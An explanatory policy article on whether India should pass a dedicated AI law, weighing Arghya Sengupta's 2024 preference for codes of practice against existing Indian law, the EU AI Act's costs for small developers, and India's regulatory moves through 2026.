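# Arghya Sengupta on whether India should pass a law on artificial intelligence

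## Who is Arghya Sengupta, and what rules for AI did India have by 2024?

Arghya Sengupta is an Indian constitutional lawyer and the founder and research director of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a New Delhi think tank that helps Indian governments write legislation. According to a press report of September 2024, he said that India was not yet ready for AI regulations and recommended codes of practice, which are sets of written commitments that developers follow voluntarily or with the backing of a statute. The main alternative was a dedicated AI law, a single statute regulating AI across all sectors, such as the EU AI Act, which had just come into force. India had no such law in 2024 and, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), still had none in May 2026. A good deal of Indian law already applied to AI when Sengupta spoke, and the case for or against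 a new statute depends partly on how far that existing law could regulate AI.

### Sengupta's career and the data protection committee

Arghya Sengupta's official profile at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy lists his fields as constitutional law and regulation of the digital economy, and describes him as a columnist for The Telegraph and The Times of India. He studied law in Bangalore and then went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, where he wrote a doctorate on the independence and accountability of Indian judges and taught administrative law until 2013. Vidhi opened in December of that year. His academic writing is mostly about courts and the Constitution.

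Sengupta's curriculum vitae (2026) also lists help with the 2016 statute behind Aadhaar, the national identity number, with the telecom regulator's net neutrality regulations of the same year, and with a 2025 statute on nuclear power. He sat on a Law Commission sub-committee that recommended 288 antiquated laws for repeal. A profile writer on the site TTEF remarks that not every problem in society deserves a law, and that few people in India understand this as well as Sengupta. But his record is at least as consistent with favouring new laws, since he has spent much of his career helping ministries to legislate.

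In 2017 the Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental right, in a case in which Sengupta argued for the State of Haryana and the telecom regulator. That summer the government had appointed a committee of experts on data protection, including Sengupta, under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna. In July 2018 the committee delivered a report and a draft Personal Data Protection Bill, which covered both companies and the state. The bill gave people rights to see, correct and transfer their data, set stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records or caste, and required companies to keep a copy of personal data in India. A new Data Protection Authority would write regulations, issue codes of practice (including codes submitted by industry bodies) and fine offenders up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The committee considered a right to object to automated decisions but left it out, reasoning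 that requiring companies to check their own systems for discrimination would work better.

Five years later, Parliament passed a different law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act). It has no separate category of sensitive data, no codes of practice, no right to transfer data between services and no general duty to keep a copy of data in India. It replaces the proposed regulator with a Data Protection Board, which rules on breaches but cannot write regulations. The central government appoints the Board's members. The committee would have allowed the state to process data for security purposes only under a law, and only where necessary and proportionate, but the Act lets the government exempt its own agencies by notification. The privacy scholar Greenleaf, in *Rules expand India's data privacy law, but slowly*, describes the result as friendly to government and business,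 with minimal but still significant rights for citizens.

Sengupta may not have agreed with every clause of the committee's joint draft, but he helped design a comprehensive statute for a digital technology, built around a strong regulator and supplemented by codes of practice. His 2024 advice on AI is therefore hard to attribute to a general dislike of technology legislation.

### What existing law reached

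India's main law on online services is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) administers. Much of its effect on AI comes from section 79, which gives an "intermediary" safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what other people post or send through its service. According to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), this protection applies only if the company does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the information. The company must also exercise due diligence under the government's rules, and it loses protection if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order or government notice.

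This scheme covers deepfakes fairly well. Suppose someone makes a false video of an actor endorsing an investment and posts it on a social network. *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study by Mohanty and Sahu (2024) for the think tank Carnegie India, lists the provisions that would apply: section 66D of the IT Act on cheating by impersonation, sections 67A and 67B if the material is obscene, the criminal code's provision on harm to reputation, and section 79 against a platform that neglects its due diligence. None of these provisions depends on whether the forger used AI.

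The Act's categories fit chatbots less well. A company whose model writes the text is not obviously carrying somebody else's words, so it may not be an intermediary, and it may not be a publisher either. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. The question was still open in July 2026. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reports that a minister told Parliament that month that a generative AI service's status depends on the nature of the service and what it does. Each company therefore has to judge its own status until a court decides.

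The IT Act deals with online content, electronic records and computer offences. A larger gap is that it sets no standard an AI system must meet before a hospital uses it to sort patients or an employer uses it to sort applicants, and it gives those patients and applicants no right to an explanation.

The DPDP Act affects AI through its rules on personal data. A developer that trains a model on people's personal data will generally need their consent or another ground that the Act recognises, and a company that loses such data must report the breach. But the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which includes much of what developers collect from the web. Nor does it cover harm that involves no personal data, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Consent also gives people little protection once someone else holds their data. An expert whom Mohanty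 and Sahu interviewed described a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then reuses it to train a model without the patient's knowledge. Mohanty and Sahu suggested that India consider a new right to object to automated decisions, which neither the DPDP Act nor the committee's earlier bill contains.

In September 2024 the DPDP Act had been passed but was not yet in operation. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that MeitY issued the rules it needed only in November 2025, and that the Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027. Anyone who argued in 2024 that India should rely on existing law was therefore relying, for personal data, on an Act that nobody could yet enforce.

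Older statutes covered some of the rest. Mohanty and Sahu suggest, for example, that the Consumer Protection Act could apply to misleading claims about an AI product, and the laws on disability, wages and caste atrocities to discrimination by recruitment software. They interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, all anonymously, and drew on many other discussions. The common view was that existing law could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. Their sources disagreed about how far the old laws would apply to AI. One legal expert proposed spending six to twelve months applying them to real uses of AI to find out, which suggests that in late 2024 people were judging this more by reading the statutes than from experience of enforcing them.

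### How a sectoral regulator can act

Under sectoral regulation, the existing authority for each field regulates AI in that field, often without needing a new statute. In lending, for example, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, licenses or registers banks and finance companies, and the banking statutes let it issue binding directions to them. Its digital lending guidelines of September 2022 required lenders to record a borrower's economic profile and to assess creditworthiness in an auditable way. This duty applies whether a loan officer or a machine-learning model makes the assessment.

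The Reserve Bank has since become more explicit. In June 2026 it published draft guidance on the risks of relying on models, which Nadkarni notes covers AI systems and third-party models at banks, finance companies and credit information companies. The Reserve Bank holds the lender responsible, so it doesn't need to regulate the software vendor. The lender has to use its contract with the vendor to obtain whatever documents and tests the Reserve Bank expects.

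The method works only where a regulator already has authority over the firm. Chambers lists several other regulators with such authority, including the securities regulator for stock exchanges and brokers and the drug regulator for medical devices that use AI. No such licensing authority oversees employers that screen applicants with software or makers of general-purpose chatbots. Regulators also had the power to act well before they took much action specific to AI. According to Mohanty and Sahu, the central bank and the telecom regulator had only begun to set out the risks of AI in 2024.

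### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

MeitY addressed chatbots and deepfakes through advisories, which are quicker to issue than laws or formal rules. An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. MeitY issued three on this subject in under three months, as India prepared for a general election.

The first advisory, issued on 26 December 2023, responded to the spread of deepfakes and added few new requirements. According to the media-law site IPRMENTLAW, it required intermediaries to tell users clearly which content the IT Act's rules prohibit.

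The second advisory, issued on 1 March 2024, went much further. It followed a dispute over an answer by Google's chatbot Gemini to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which had angered the government. MeitY told intermediaries and "platforms" to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. According to *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*, a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, companies also had to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable, prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and mark synthetic material that could serve as a deepfake so that its first originator could be identified. They had fifteen days to report what they had done.

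Industry, especially start-ups, objected at once. The advisory did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable", and every large language model is unreliable to some degree. It also did not explain how to apply for permission or what evidence applicants should supply. The junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then wrote on the social network X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups, although the text contained no such limit.

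On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a third, which no longer required permission or a status report. It kept the labelling duties and the warnings about bias and elections. Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight* reports that the ministry sent the new version to eight of the largest intermediaries, including Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw this retreat as evidence of the government's agility. Mohanty and Sahu saw a divided administration, citing an official who suggested to them that the March advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. Their account explains more because it also covers why the original demand was so abrupt, but it rests on a single unnamed official.

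### Why the legal force of the advisories was in doubt

Under the IT Act, the government can make binding rules, but it must publish them and lay them before Parliament. The advisories did not go through this process, and *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, states that they "do not constitute binding rules under Indian law". Yet MeitY had worded them as requirements and warned of prosecution.

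The lawyer Tripathy (2024) wrote in *Analysis* that MeitY cited no specific provision as the source of its authority, although it often referred to Rule 3 of the 2021 rules for intermediaries, which contains their due diligence duties. An advisory that only spelled out what Rule 3 already required, such as keeping misinformation off a service, was not binding in its own right, but a company that ignored it might well breach the rule itself and so might lose safe harbour. The permission requirement rested on no existing duty, because nothing in the IT Act empowers MeitY to license AI models, and Tripathy considered it arguably an overreach.

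Companies therefore had to guess whether the advisories were binding. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva describes advisories of this period as legally ambiguous, and says platforms complied to manage risk, not because any provision made compliance a condition of safe harbour. In March 2026, MeitY proposed a rule that would make compliance with its written advisories part of due diligence, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reported. This supports the firm's reading, because the rule would have been largely unnecessary if the earlier advisories had clearly been binding.

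### The Digital India Act

In 2022 and 2023 the government also proposed a more permanent measure, a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act, and presented it at a public consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. The slides, MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), are the fullest public statement of what the law would have contained.

In the slides, MeitY proposed to define and regulate "hi-risk AI systems" through a legal and institutional framework for quality testing, which would cover algorithmic accountability, security vulnerabilities, ad targeting and content moderation. Users would gain rights against automated decision-making and against discrimination. Digital businesses would have to carry out periodic risk assessments and be open about their algorithms. MeitY also proposed to treat AI as one of several classes of intermediary, each with its own rules, and asked on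 one slide whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all. An annex listed the IT Act's weaknesses, including its lack of adequate rules for assessing high-risk automated decision-making systems.

This proposed statute covered the whole internet, and only a small part of it dealt with AI. It would still have put binding duties on high-risk AI in every sector, which none of the instruments available in 2024 did. The slides don't show how strict those duties would have been, because they contain headings and bullet points but no thresholds, penalties or definition of high risk. Yet in April 2023, a month after the presentation, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI.

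The proposal then lost momentum. In December 2023 Chandrasekhar said that the Act was unlikely before the general election because too little time remained for consultation, according to Rediff's *Digital India Act Delay* (2023). After the election S. Krishnan, MeitY's senior civil servant, told Grover (2025), in *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*, that the existing framework for AI was satisfactory for the moment. Chambers wrote in May 2026 that the Act had been in draft since 2023, but the lawyers Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) note in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the government had circulated only the presentation, not a draft. Krishnan announced in July 2026 that work on AI regulation would begin, but the Digital India Act has not reached Parliament. In November 2026 officials were discussing an amendment to section 79 of the IT Act, which the Digital India Act would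 have replaced.

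## What has Sengupta said about an AI law, and how strong is his argument?

Sengupta's clearest public statement on regulating AI is a single sentence of reported speech from a conference in Hyderabad in September 2024. The only reason it gives for waiting is the harm to small developers. That harm is real, but it is a much stronger argument against some kinds of AI law than others.

### His statements from 2021 to 2026

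Sengupta's CV lists a strategy paper on "responsible AI for the Indian justice system", which Vidhi published in April 2021. The title mentions only the justice system, not a general AI law.

Sengupta made the Hyderabad statement on the second day of the Global AI Summit, in a panel discussion called "Building Trust into AI Systems". Kashyap (2024) covered it for The New Indian Express on 7 September in *India Not Yet Ready for AI Regulations, Says Experts*. The panellists disagreed on how to adapt rules like the EU AI Act. Sengupta said that India was not yet ready for AI regulations and that they could affect small innovators and developers the most. He recommended adopting "certain codes of practice" to make AI more responsible.

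The headline credits this view to "experts", but Sengupta is the only speaker in the article who expresses it. Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, talked about developers' role in building models, and the speakers from Georgia Tech talked mainly about useful applications. A website about Abraham reproduces the article with a background note that says Sengupta advocated "industry-led" codes. Kashyap's article doesn't use that phrase, and it doesn't say who Sengupta thought should write the codes or whether a statute should back them. Under the data protection bill he helped draft in 2018, a regulator would have issued codes, so there is no good reason to assume that he meant self-regulation.

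"Not yet ready" is also vague. It could mean that Indian regulators lacked the expertise, that Indian companies could not afford the cost, or that the technology was changing too fast. The remark about small developers suggests the second meaning but does not rule out the others. "Yet" implies he would accept regulation at some point, but the article gives no condition or date.

The Telegraph published Sengupta's column "New Colonialists" on 18 February 2026 (Sengupta, 2026). His curriculum vitae describes it as about "preserving sovereignty and autonomy in the AI age", a description that does not mention legislation. The CV lists only a small selection of his more than 200 columns, and it lists none on sectoral regulation, MeitY's advisories, the Digital India Act or the EU AI Act.

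### Why small developers might suffer most

Kashyap's one sentence states a conclusion and a worry but not the reasoning that connects them. That reasoning is most likely about fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells.

Suppose a law requires anyone who sells recruitment software to test it for bias, document how it works and employ someone to oversee compliance. Suppose also that this costs €100,000 a year, an invented figure, whether the software has ten customers or ten thousand. A company with a turnover of €2 million would spend 5% of it on compliance, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion would spend 0.005%. A fixed cost therefore takes a larger share of a smaller company's turnover, unlike costs that rise with sales, such as checking each customer's installation.

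A start-up may also have to pay to comply before it has sold anything. Some founders would then give up or never start, leaving customers with fewer suppliers, most of them large. If a code of practice could achieve much of the same good conduct more cheaply, India would do better to start with one.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies to almost every regulation. Hygiene rules cost a small restaurant more per meal than a large chain, yet few people think small restaurants should be exempt. A fixed cost is a reason to ask whether a rule prevents enough harm to justify it, and Sengupta does not address that question in his reported remarks. A small developer can also create a large risk. Five people can write a screening tool that hundreds of employers use, and the harm to a rejected applicant is the same whether the supplier is a start-up or a large company.

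The argument also depends on small developers escaping these costs when there is no AI law. They didn't in March 2024, when MeitY issued an advisory demanding permission for under-tested models. The advisory had no clear basis in statute, but it worried start-ups enough that 20 founders, investors, lawyers and policy advisers discussed it and other legal hurdles in Bengaluru that month, as Mondaq's *A Roundtable on AI Legal Hurdles and Policy Direction for Indian Entrepreneurs* records. Sectoral regulation has fixed costs too. A start-up that sells the same model to a bank, a hospital and a stockbroker may have to meet three sets of requirements, usually through its customers' contracts. A single law could in principle reduce that work, but only if it replaced the sectoral requirements rather than adding a fourth set.

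### What the EU AI Act demands of a small company

The EU AI Act is a useful test because its drafters knew about this problem and tried to reduce it. Singh and Giridhar (2024) explain in *From Brussels to New Delhi* that the Act applies across all industries and sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, identifying people in real time from their faces or other biometric data. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and public authorities' decisions to grant or withdraw welfare benefits. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other software, such as spam filters and video games, faces few or no new duties.

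A small company's burden therefore depends mostly on what it sells. A company that makes a photo editor might only have to mark its output as artificial, while one that makes recruitment software must set up a process for managing risks before its first sale, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. It must also test accuracy and security, run a quality management system, and formally assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the company can do this assessment itself. These are largely fixed costs, so Sengupta's worry does apply to this part of the Act.

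The Act gives small companies some relief. They can use a simplified form for the technical documentation and pay reduced fees where an outside body assesses the product. They also have priority access, normally free, to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under an authority's supervision. Companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million can meet parts of the quality management duty in a simpler way. But being small does not exempt a company from the main high-risk duties.

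The relief on fines is greater. Article 99 caps each fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. The table shows the effect on a small company with a turnover of €2 million.

| Breach | Maximum for a large company (the higher figure) | Maximum for a small company with €2 million turnover |
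|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140,000 |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60,000 |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €20,000 |

The most this company could have to pay for a banned practice is €140,000. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million would face a maximum of €3.5 million. Commentary on the Act often mentions the €35 million figure, which is more than seventeen times the smaller company's turnover.

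A lower maximum fine does not reduce the cost of complying, however. If compliance really did cost the recruitment company €100,000 a year, it would cost more than the largest fine for ignoring the high-risk duties, which is €60,000. A cynical founder might prefer to risk the fine, although authorities can also order an unlawful product off the market. The EU has dealt better with the danger that one penalty would destroy a small company than with the everyday cost of compliance, which is what Sengupta's argument is about.

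The size of that expense is still uncertain because the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. When Sengupta spoke, the Act had been in force for five weeks and none of its duties applied. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of whether European start-ups can survive the high-risk duties.

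The reason for the delay supports Sengupta's argument more than the missing evidence does. The technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and some member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the Act. If the EU, with its long experience of product regulation, was not ready on time, it was reasonable to doubt in 2024 that India would be.

Another argument for waiting does not depend on company size. Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a comprehensive law would probably become outdated quickly. The EU's experience partly supports this. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Singh and Giridhar point out that these models still fall outside the Act's risk levels because they have so many uses.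 But the rules for recruitment or welfare systems have aged better, since they depend on what a system decides about people and much less on the technology inside it.

Some Indian developers cannot avoid the EU's AI Act, because it applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and to some whose systems produce output that people use there. Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* predicts that the most comprehensive regime will in effect set standards for everyone else. An Indian start-up with European customers would have to pay for much of the compliance work even if India passed no law, so a compatible Indian law might add little to its costs. Sengupta's argument is stronger for a company that sells only in India.

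The argument is weakest where the state itself uses AI. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that India should borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's mistakes, and hold the state to the same standard as business. Europe did not fully hold the state to that standard. Its Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but, as Singh and Giridhar note, allows it for policing and migration. Requiring a government department to explain why its software stopped someone's pension would cost the department money. Some of that cost might reach a small supplier through a contract, but protecting start-ups is a poor reason to deny the pensioner an explanation.

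### What a code of practice can and cannot do

Sengupta's alternative was a code of practice, and its effect depends heavily on whether there is a law behind it.

Without a statute, a code written by a group of companies, a ministry or an independent body applies only to developers who choose to sign it. A company that signs and then skips a bias test it promised to run may lose customers or government contracts. If it advertised its compliance, it may also have misled consumers, which existing law can punish. But the careless developers who most need a code are also the most likely not to sign it. A company that never signed has broken no promise, and the people its product harms gain no new right to compensation.

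This kind of code is cheap and easy to revise, and it lets a small developer adopt the parts that suit its product. A lead author of India's non-binding 2025 guidelines similarly told the German broadcaster DW that self-regulation and voluntary measures give developers more freedom to innovate. But developers can also choose to do nothing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is an example of the other arrangement. The AI Act imposes the duties, and the code describes in detail how a developer can meet them. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A longer chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" if training them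 took more than 10^25 calculations.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether it follows the code. A developer that refuses must show compliance in another way. Meta, whose policy director sat on the panel with Sengupta, refused to sign in July 2025 and remained subject to the Act. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

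Policy Circle calls codes of this kind "safe harbours" that lower the cost of compliance. They plausibly do lower it, since a developer with a detailed code spends less on working out what a vague duty means. But "safe harbour" overstates the protection, because following the EU code does not conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the Act.

The European code is only a partial model for what Sengupta wanted. Few small companies train general-purpose models, so most of the code's requirements apply to large ones. Small developers still benefit, because the transparency chapter requires those large companies to give information about a model to businesses that build products on it. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model needs to know what the model can do and where it fails, but has little power to negotiate for that information. In this case, a binding duty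 on large companies lowers a small company's costs. Sengupta's reported argument leaves out this possibility, which is a good reason not to treat "regulation" as a single burden on all developers.

### Ajay Kumar's case for acting at once

Less than two weeks after the Hyderabad panel, Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, argued in Business Standard that India must not delay comprehensive AI rules (Kumar, 2024, *Regulation.ai@India*). India had taken nearly five years longer than the EU, whose data protection law took effect in 2018, to pass its own DPDP Act, and Kumar thought a similar delay with AI would be too risky. He listed dangers including cyberattacks, surveillance, deepfakes and the loss of human skills. He added that many Indians had only recently come online and might not know how to protect themselves.

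Kumar's proposal has three risk levels. Developers of limited-risk applications would self-certify that they followed good practice. Moderate-risk applications would have to meet a regulator's norms and undergo periodic audits by outside professionals. High-risk applications would need detailed scrutiny before release, and those that could seriously affect human life, national sovereignty or public order could operate only under government supervision and with a human involved. Kumar also wanted sector-specific standards and compensation for people whom AI harms.

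Kumar's lightest level would let developers self-certify, but only after third-party professionals had assessed which level the application belonged to. Every application would need this assessment before release, even a quiz app built by a student. The EU AI Act generally lets developers classify their own products, so on this point Kumar's scheme would be harder on small developers. Kumar would also require every AI system to keep an audit trail of its decisions. The scheme is close to the kind of regulation that Sengupta's argument counts against most.

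Kumar's scheme also supports the claim that India was not ready. He presented the new jobs for risk analysts and AI forensic experts as a benefit of regulation, and he wanted the government to develop these professionals. But if the law had taken effect before enough of them existed, developers would have had to wait for assessments, and large companies can wait longer than start-ups. He also said the government should create no new inspectors, so it is unclear who would supervise the high-risk applications.

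The comparison with data protection helps Kumar less than it first appears to. India set up its expert committee in 2017, which was not especially late, yet the resulting law will not take full effect until 2027. An AI law started early might have taken just as long. But if an Indian law takes ten years from committee to enforcement, it is a serious mistake to wait until the country is ready before starting to write one. Singh and Giridhar made this point in May 2024, when they put the consultation behind the EU AI Act at five years and urged Indian policymakers to start inviting views.

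Meanwhile, the lack of rules harms other people. Singh and Giridhar note that companies in India were already using AI in insurance and employment with no legal obligation to disclose it or to prioritize fair and accurate results. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, call for comprehensive legislation focused on protecting workers. A rejected applicant or policyholder may never learn that software was involved, and a voluntary code gives them no remedy if the company has not signed it.

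The best reply to Kumar is that urgency justifies starting work on a law, but not imposing untested duties on every developer. Parliament could begin with the few uses where a wrong decision does serious harm, set a later starting date for small companies, and publish standards and train assessors before enforcing anything. Sengupta's argument is a good reason to design a law this way, but a weak reason to have no law at all. One sentence of reported speech is not enough to show that he was arguing against having a law.

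## How does his position stand after India's policy changes of 2025 and 2026?

In November 2025 the Indian government chose to favour voluntary measures and not to pass a dedicated AI law for the time being, which was close to what Sengupta had advised in September 2024. By October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, was saying it was time to regulate. As of 6 December 2026 MeitY had not published the consultation paper he had promised, so it is unclear whether the planned law would burden the small developers Sengupta wanted to protect.

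### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines, which do not bind companies, on 5 November 2025, after a subcommittee had put a draft report out for public comment. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to Parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, summarises the guidelines' contents: seven principles, recommendations in six areas, a timetable for action, and practical guidance for companies and regulators. The principles include "Innovation over Restraint", accountability, fairness and making AI systems "understandable by design".

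On 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India could rely on existing laws and the regulators of individual industries, and did not need a single cross-sector AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It accepted that AI could cause bias, exclusion and unfair results, but expected the IT Act and data protection law to deal with many of the risks.

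Sengupta had reached nearly the same conclusion for a different reason. The government thought existing law was good enough, while he reportedly worried that new rules would hurt small developers. If existing law turns out not to cover biased recruitment software, the government loses its reason for waiting, but a new law would still cost start-ups just as much.

The Guidelines are also vaguer than the codes of practice he recommended. A code can commit a developer to testing a recruitment tool for bias before each release, and an outsider can check whether it did, whereas a principle of fairness leaves the developer to decide what to test, if anything.

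### The rules on AI-generated content

Three months after the Guidelines, MeitY made binding rules for one kind of AI output by amending the 2021 rules under the IT Act, which required no new statute. The amendments took effect on 20 February 2026. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that they cover sound, images and video that someone has created or altered with AI and that appear real. The rules cover a realistic video of a politician giving a speech that never happened, for example. Routine editing, such as brightening a wedding photograph, is exempt, as are accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work.

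Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove this kind of content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. Intermediaries must also use technical measures against unlawful AI content, label permitted AI content clearly, and attach metadata that allows its origin to be traced. A company that does not comply loses its safe harbour under section 79, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. MeitY has since proposed that the label stay visible for the whole length of a video.

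The rules ended the purely voluntary approach to deepfakes. They set no standard for software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or advises doctors.

### The parliamentary committee's recommendation

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, presented its report on 30 March 2026. According to the *Standing Committee Report Summary* by PRS Legislative Research, an independent research group, the committee recommended "exploring possibility of a comprehensive legislation to prevent misuse of AI". It was asking the government to consider a law on misuse, though headlines such as telecomlive's *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law* made the recommendation sound firmer. The recommendation leaves open whether such a law would only punish misuse, for example by a fraudster who clones someone's voice, or would also require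 the start-up that wrote the voice software to check its customers.

The committee was not well placed to judge what a law would cost small companies. It held five hearings, and the witnesses listed in its report's introduction all came from ministries and public agencies. The report also described the rules on AI-generated content as a draft and urged MeitY to speed them up, although they had been in force for five weeks when the committee adopted the report.

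MeitY made the main case against a dedicated law in early 2026. telecomlive reports that the government still considered existing laws sufficient. MeitY's reason, given in its submission to the committee, was that the IT Act is "technology-neutral" and applies to every computer system, whether or not it uses AI. On this view, a forged video is unlawful because of what it depicts and whom it deceives, so a special AI law would add little. This is a good argument about deepfakes, but it is much weaker for automated decisions about borrowers or job applicants, for which the IT Act sets no standard.

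### The turn towards a dedicated law

The government was already reviewing its position by the spring. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) describes a new official group, the AIGEG, whose tasks include finding gaps in regulation and assessing whether the law needs amending. In June Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that India had written its information technology law long before the rapid rise of AI and might need a new legal framework. That month अंशु (2026) reported in Hindi for Business Standard that an AI bill could reach Parliament within the year. One purpose of the bill was to give the central government legal power to hold someone accountable when an AI tool or service breaks the rules.

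On 3 July Krishnan of MeitY became the most explicit official supporter of a dedicated law. According to The Pioneer, he said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He did not name a harm that existing law had failed to cover. Jain and Tiwari make a more specific case for a law, based on protecting workers.

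On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) took its headline from his remarks.

The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists the topics Vaishnaw had in mind: safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and retraining for workers. He also said that industry would have to take "primary responsibility" and that law alone could not regulate AI. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, combining technical tools with legal duties. This left room for a fairly light law. On 23 October he went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a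 law and additional regulation, but EconoTimes notes that he did not say what had changed the government's mind.

The consultation paper did not appear in the promised month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. A bill before the end of the year is now very unlikely. MeitY has not published any proposed duties, penalties or thresholds, and it has not publicly settled whom a law would bind.

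Officials' remarks suggest two possible scopes for a law. In July Krishnan spoke of guardrails for AI platforms that would not stifle innovation. The news agency IANS, in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), described a framework aimed at the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, with flexibility for start-ups. In October, however, Vaishnaw named banking, insurance, manufacturing and services as sectors rapidly adopting AI. A law for frontier models would bind a handful of companies, most of them foreign, whereas a law for AI in all those sectors could bind every start-up that sells a credit-scoring tool.

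### Do the 2026 rules fall on small developers?

Sengupta has made no known public statement about these events. Applying his 2024 argument to them is analysis, not his view.

The three-hour deadline is the most expensive part of the rules on AI-generated content, because an order can arrive at any time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes four people working 42 hours each. Instagram already has moderators working at all hours. A start-up with five employees would need almost its whole staff, though in practice it could put someone on call and would probably receive few orders. The deadline matters mainly to services that host content, since an image generator that keeps no copies of its pictures has little to remove.

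MeitY's draft labelling rules covered not only social networks but also services that let people create or alter synthetic content, so even a small face-swapping app could be in scope. Writing the software to add a label and metadata is the kind of fixed cost that worries Sengupta, but it is probably modest because the same code can label every image.

The penalty also falls hardest on large platforms. A social network that loses safe harbour may become liable for what millions of people post, while a small developer whose own model makes an image may never have had that protection. Sengupta's objection therefore has little force against these rules. But one reason the rules place little burden on small developers is that they don't cover most of the products those developers sell.

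### Have voluntary measures worked?

There is very little evidence either way. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, participating organisations made voluntary commitments to be more open about how people use AI and to test their systems better in multiple languages. In March, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology wrote that it hoped the summit's outcomes would be implemented "both in letter and spirit". It reported no results, but a month was too short to expect any. A proper test would compare companies that made a commitment with similar companies that did not, and check whether the first group ran more tests or caused fewer harms.

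Deepfakes come closest to such a test. In its 2024 advisories, MeitY asked companies to label them. It made labelling compulsory two years later, which suggests that it no longer thought requests were enough. But it may have had reason to tighten the rules even if platforms had cooperated, since Vaishnaw said in October that deepfakes were improving rapidly and becoming harder to recognise.

The government could use its purchasing to strengthen a code of practice without a statute. The New Indian Express reports that it plans to select a panel of companies and start-ups, which can then bid for departments' AI contracts. If the government admitted only developers that followed the code, and removed those that broke it, developers would have a commercial reason to comply. This would help most where the state uses AI, for example to decide who receives a pension. It would not cover a private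 employer's software, and a start-up would still have to pay for compliance before winning its first contract.

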